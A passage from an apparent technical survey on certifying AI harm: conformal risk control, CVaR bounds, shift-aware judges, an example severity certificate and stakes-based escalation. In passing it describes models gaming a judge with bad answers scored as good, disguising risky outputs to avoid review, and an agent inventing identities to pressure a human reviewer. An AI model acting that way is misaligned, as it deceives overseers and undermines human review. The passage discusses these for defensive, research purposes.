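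According to *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), existing methods get around the theorem by assuming a maximum, a limit on the variance or a condition on the tail. Methods designed for heavy tails also need such an assumption. For example, *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) requires a known upper limit on the variance or on another moment of order greater than one.

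The bound on average harm depends heavily on which assumption the developer makes. In the medicine example, harm cannot exceed 10,000. With 500 labelled cases and this cap alone, Hoeffding's inequality gives 90% confidence that true average harm is at most 480 above the sample average. If the developer also knows that the standard deviation of harm is at most 995, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality reduces this margin to 134. But the developer cannot learn the standard deviation from the 500 cases without assuming something about cases outside the sample.

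Collecting more data may not help much if severe cases are rare enough. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) considers mixtures in which a small component produces the extreme values, and concludes that one cannot expect confidence intervals for the average to shrink as the sample grows. Here the extreme values are the harm that the audit is supposed to measure, so auditors can't discard them as errors, as statisticians often do.

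### Capping harm and limiting its average

The method in *Conformal Risk Control* replaces the count of disagreements with a graded loss that has a known maximum, B. To apply it to harm, suppose a judge accepts an output only if its score passes a threshold, and rejected outputs do no harm. As the threshold rises, the harm on each calibration case can only fall. The developer picks the lowest threshold at which

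(total harm on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding B counts the next, unseen case as causing the maximum harm. If the later cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, the average harm per case is then at most α.

In one test, a model had to mark polyps in colonoscopy images, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits must therefore have exceeded 10%. This guarantee allows that, as does the one in *SCOPE*.

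Treating the unseen case as the worst possible one adds little to the bound when the loss cannot exceed 1, but much more when harm can reach 10,000. With that cap and 500 calibration cases, the added term alone is about 20, so the method cannot certify an average harm below about 20. Certifying an average of 1 takes 9,999 cases even if none of them shows any harm, and almost a million cases if the cap is a million. The method allows for harms larger than any in the sample, up to the cap B, but gives no protection against harm above B.

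The formula also depends on harm falling as the judge becomes stricter. Harm per case falls, but harm per accepted output may rise, because a stricter judge may reject mostly good outputs. If harm can rise, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to B. One remedy is to replace each case's loss with the highest loss it has at the same threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead extends the guarantee to stable procedures, roughly those whose results barely change when one calibration case is added.

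### Limiting the worst fraction of cases

An average harm of 1 could mean that every output does harm of 1, or that one output in 10,000 does harm of 10,000 and the rest do none. CVaR distinguishes these cases by averaging harm over only the worst outputs. For the worst 1%, that average is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR to limit toxic text. For each prompt, a language model writes several responses, and the method keeps those that a machine scores below a threshold. The loss is the worst human toxicity rating among the responses it keeps, or zero if it keeps none and declines to answer. The researchers raise the threshold until an upper bound on CVaR reaches the target α. CVaR is then at most α with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets, provided that later prompts come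 from the same distribution as the calibration prompts and ratings have known limits.

Their main version calculates this bound from the sorted losses and adds a margin based on a normal approximation, so the guarantee is only approximate for a finite sample. They tested it on 10,000 prompts, using 60% for calibration. The toxicity model Detoxify stood in for the human raters, and a version of it trained on biased data served as the machine scorer. The targets ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and average CVaR stayed below them. The stand-in human scores had a heavier upper tail than the machine scores, so using the machine scores alone would have understated how toxic the worst outputs were.

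This version does not account for severe losses that are missing from the sample. A failure with a probability of 0.000016 has about a 91% chance of not appearing among 6,000 calibration prompts. Missing it hardly matters when losses are toxicity ratings no higher than 1, but if the failure caused a loss of one million, it would add 160 to the CVaR of the worst tenth.

Chen and colleagues also give versions that are valid for finite samples, because they assume the maximum loss for the part of the tail that the sample cannot determine. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, one of these treats the worst 1.75% of cases as maximally toxic. This alone adds 0.175 to the bound on the CVaR of the worst tenth, so the bound would exceed the strictest target of 0.15 even if every calibration rating were zero.

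Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, remove the failure probability δ, although their guarantee averages over calibration sets. It relies on a standard fact about CVaR over a worst share s of cases. For any number t,

CVaR ≤ t + (average amount by which the loss exceeds t) / s.

The right side is an ordinary average, so conformal risk control can limit it. The losses must again be exchangeable, have a known maximum and move in one direction as the threshold changes. Dividing by s increases the amount of data required. With a cap of 10,000, keeping the CVaR of the worst 1% below 1 requires about a million clean calibration cases, a hundred times as many as keeping average harm below 1.

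They also train the model with the risk limit in place and then calibrate it again on fresh data. They tested this on a battery operator that trades electricity using predicted prices. Average profit was 7.2% to 22.6% higher than when they applied the limit only after training. For a CVaR target of 10, measured CVaR was between 6.6 and 8.1. However, they based the maximum loss on the training and validation data, where no loss at full trading volume exceeded 100. Price spikes are the main danger in this business, and one that caused a loss of 1,000 would violate the assumption behind the guarantee.

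A follow-up paper, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that later cases resemble earlier ones. Its method receives the true loss after each decision and then tightens or loosens the threshold. After T decisions, the CVaR of the losses so far is at most α + C/√T, even if an adversary chose the cases. The losses still need a known range, and C depends on it.

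The researchers again simulated human toxicity ratings, this time for responses from Llama 3.2-3B. They set a CVaR target of 0.1 for the worst 15% of cases, and CVaR stayed near that target even when they made the responses steadily more toxic. The proven limit is much looser. With these settings, it allows CVaR to exceed the target by about 0.16 after 10,000 decisions, and reducing this excess to 0.01 would take more than two million decisions. If harm could reach 10,000 instead of 1, the limit would allow an excess of about 1,600 after the same 10,000 decisions. The method also corrects its threshold only after a failure, so it is little help if even one failure is unacceptable.

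### Judges designed for changing data

Three judge methods from autumn 2026 address changes in the data, but none measures harm. *SHIFT-JEV* handles kinds of input that the developer already knows about. It certifies a separate abstention threshold for each kind, using labelled data, the binomial bound and a fixed sequence of tests. Inputs it does not recognise, and all inputs after an alarm, get a stricter threshold. Its error rate exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 9 to 14 for ordinary conformal prediction sets. The results depended on the quality of the risk score and the data used to certify the thresholds, and sorting inputs between thresholds made little difference.

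This restores the guarantee on the error rate for known kinds of input. The researchers state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. Their measure of unfamiliar inputs uses only the text of the task, not the options the model chooses between. If a judge's options were two answers, the measure would not change when a new policy wrote them.

Shihab and Afrin's method corrects for changes in how common each group of cases is. In 336 transfers where the researchers changed only these proportions, its prediction sets contained the truth 97.3% of the time and fell short of the 90% target in 13 transfers. Ordinary calibration reached 95.4% and fell short in 44. With a slightly stricter target of 92.5%, ordinary calibration reached 97.1% and fell short in 16, so most of the method's gain came from being more cautious.

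New labels can reveal changes that this correction misses. In the tests, the largest lower bound on the sum of the guarantee's two total-variation terms was 0.074. If harm can reach 10,000, a total-variation change of that size could raise average harm by as much as 740, so such a result would be a good reason to withdraw a certificate.

*Range-GRPO* is the only one of the three that follows a policy through training. At each step, a classifier estimates density ratios by comparing a few features of the judge's assessments under the current and original policies. The method uses these ratios to reweight the calibration errors, then gives each response a range of plausible rewards between 0 and 1. Training gives less weight to comparisons between responses with wide ranges. If a response's features were very rare in the original data, its range can widen to the full scale. On reasoning benchmarks,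 average accuracy was 5.2% higher than with the strongest competing method on familiar tasks and 7.0% higher on unfamiliar ones.

The correction is meant to keep the true reward inside the range at a stated rate. It assumes that the same features of an assessment still correspond to about the same true reward. That assumption fails if the model learns to write bad answers that the judge assesses like good ones. Even a correct range does not limit harm, because a muddled answer and one that recommends an overdose could both have a true reward of 0.

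### What a severity certificate must state

None of these methods produces a complete certificate of severity, but their parts can be combined. Suppose a developer has audited a chatbot that answers questions about medicine, and now wants to draw two answers to each question and release the one the judge prefers. This can at most double any answer's probability. The certificate could look like this, with invented numbers:

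| What it states | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm scale | 1 for a muddled answer, 10,000 for a tenfold overdose |
| Cap on harm | 10,000 per answer, because each answer reaches one household |
| Limit on the policy | Density ratio of at most 2 between the new policy and the audited one, for each whole answer |
| Tail assumption | None beyond the cap |
| Sample | 30,000 random answers from the audited policy, none of which did harm above 10 after the judge's check; average harm of 0.20 |
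| Limit on average harm | 2.5 per answer under the new policy, with 90% confidence |
| Limit on CVaR | 210 for the worst 1% of answers, with the same confidence |
| When it lapses | On any change to the model, judge, kinds of question or use of the answers that the stated limits do not cover |

The calculation separates small harms from large ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, harms of up to 10 add at most 0.27 to the average under the audited policy. The audit found no larger harm in 30,000 answers, so the rate of larger harms is at most 1 in 10,000, and they add at most 1 to the average. Each of these two bounds has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence, and average harm is then at most 1.27. Allowing every probability to double raises this limit to about 2.5. With a KL limit of 0.01 nats instead of the density-ratio cap, the same audit would support only a weaker limit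 of about 39.

The harm scale needs grading rules that different reviewers apply in the same way. If reviewers recognise only half of the severe failures they read, the limit on the rate of severe failures doubles. The cap on harm also needs a justification that doesn't depend on the sample. An answer to one family can do only limited harm, but the same text in a medical handbook could affect thousands of patients.

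Instead of relying on the cap, the developer could assume a rate at which the probability of larger harms falls. If the probability of harm above t fell as 1/t² beyond 10, large harms would add at most 0.002 to the audited policy's average, 500 times less than with the cap. But the audit found no harm above 10, so it provides no evidence for this assumption. Even 25 severe cases would be too few. If the exponent estimated from them were 1.5, its 95% range would run from about 0.9 to 2.1, and average harm is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less. Evidence for the assumed rate would have to come from elsewhere, such as incident records or physical limits on what the system can do.

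A certificate for an agent must also limit the density ratio for the whole task and measure the harm of whole tasks, because caps on single actions multiply with each step.

A certificate should lapse when any of these conditions stops holding. Further training would end it if the policy moves beyond the stated ratio, measured from the audited policy and not from the previous version. A new judge, a different mix of questions or permission to send prescriptions directly to a pharmacy would also end it. A single case of harm above the cap would show that the cap was wrong. The developer must also report failed audits. If a bad policy has a 5% chance of passing each audit, a developer who runs the audit 14 times with new samples has about an even chance of getting at least one pass.

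### Escalating by stakes

A judge can reduce harm by passing difficult cases to a human, but published methods usually choose these cases by confidence. In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) pair a main model with a more cautious guardian, which can be a model or a human expert. If the main model scores one option well above the rest, the system takes it. Otherwise, the guardian chooses among the options with scores close to the highest. Overman and Bayati use conformal risk control to set how large the gap in scores must be, which lets them limit the average of any bounded loss, such as a safety score. In their tests, a few hundred calibration examples were enough.

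They also prove that their rule is close to the best possible, but only among rules that use the gap between the main model's scores. A rule that also accounts for the stakes can do better. Suppose a judge has a 1% chance of being wrong about a dose, where an error does harm of 10,000, and a 30% chance of being wrong about a poem, where an error does harm of 1. The expected harm is 100 for the dose and 0.3 for the poem. If the burden of a human review is equivalent to a harm of 1, the developer should send the dose to a human and let the judge decide about the poem, even though the judge is more confident about the dose.

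Sorting cases by stakes can also greatly reduce the number of calibration cases a certificate needs. Suppose dosing questions make up 1% of a general assistant's prompts, and answers to all other questions can do harm of at most 10. If humans reliably review every dosing answer, the cap for the remaining cases falls from 10,000 to 10. Conformal risk control then needs 9 calibration cases instead of 9,999 to reduce the added term to 1.

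This works only if the system recognises when the stakes are high. If it misses one dosing question in a hundred, unreviewed dosing answers make up one in 10,000 of all answers and can add as much as 1 to average harm. The stakes may not be visible in the output. "Take two tablets" may be right for an adult and dangerous for a child the user never mentioned, and a small change to a program may look routine although millions of people will install it. Training could make high stakes harder to recognise, because a model that gets higher rewards when it avoids review could learn to make risky outputs look ordinary.

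Judging the stakes by what the system can do is safer than judging them by what its output looks like. A developer can require approval for any payment above a fixed amount or any change to software that other people use. If the agent cannot bypass the payment limit, also limiting the number of payments caps the financial loss. Such rules don't help with advice, because the harm depends on what the reader does with it. Human review is also fallible. In the AISI exercise described earlier, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer who was reviewing its code.

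### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

A developer could reasonably object that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic to use. In the example certificate, almost four fifths of the limit on the audited policy's average harm comes from unobserved failures. The sets that Shihab and Afrin produced on natural task changes usually left open whether the judge was right. In Chen and colleagues' online toxicity experiment, the comparison method used a fixed threshold that kept CVaR far below the target and made the model much more restrictive than necessary. Developers will probably ignore certificates that make a system nearly useless.

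This is a good objection to using the bound as a forecast. A developer choosing between two systems should also estimate the harm each will probably do, and these estimates can be far below the bounds. But a low estimate from a clean sample is not a reason to discard the bound, especially if the developer then trains the model on the judge's scores, because training can make the judge's rare mistakes common.

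A pessimistic bound can still be low enough to support releasing the chatbot. For example, if people who look up doses without the chatbot suffer average harm of 5 per question, a certified limit of 2.5 is low enough. If the limit is too high, auditing ten times as many answers without finding a severe failure would cut the contribution from unseen failures to a tenth, and so would lowering the cap from 10,000 to 1,000. If the developer can do neither, a pharmacist should check the doses.
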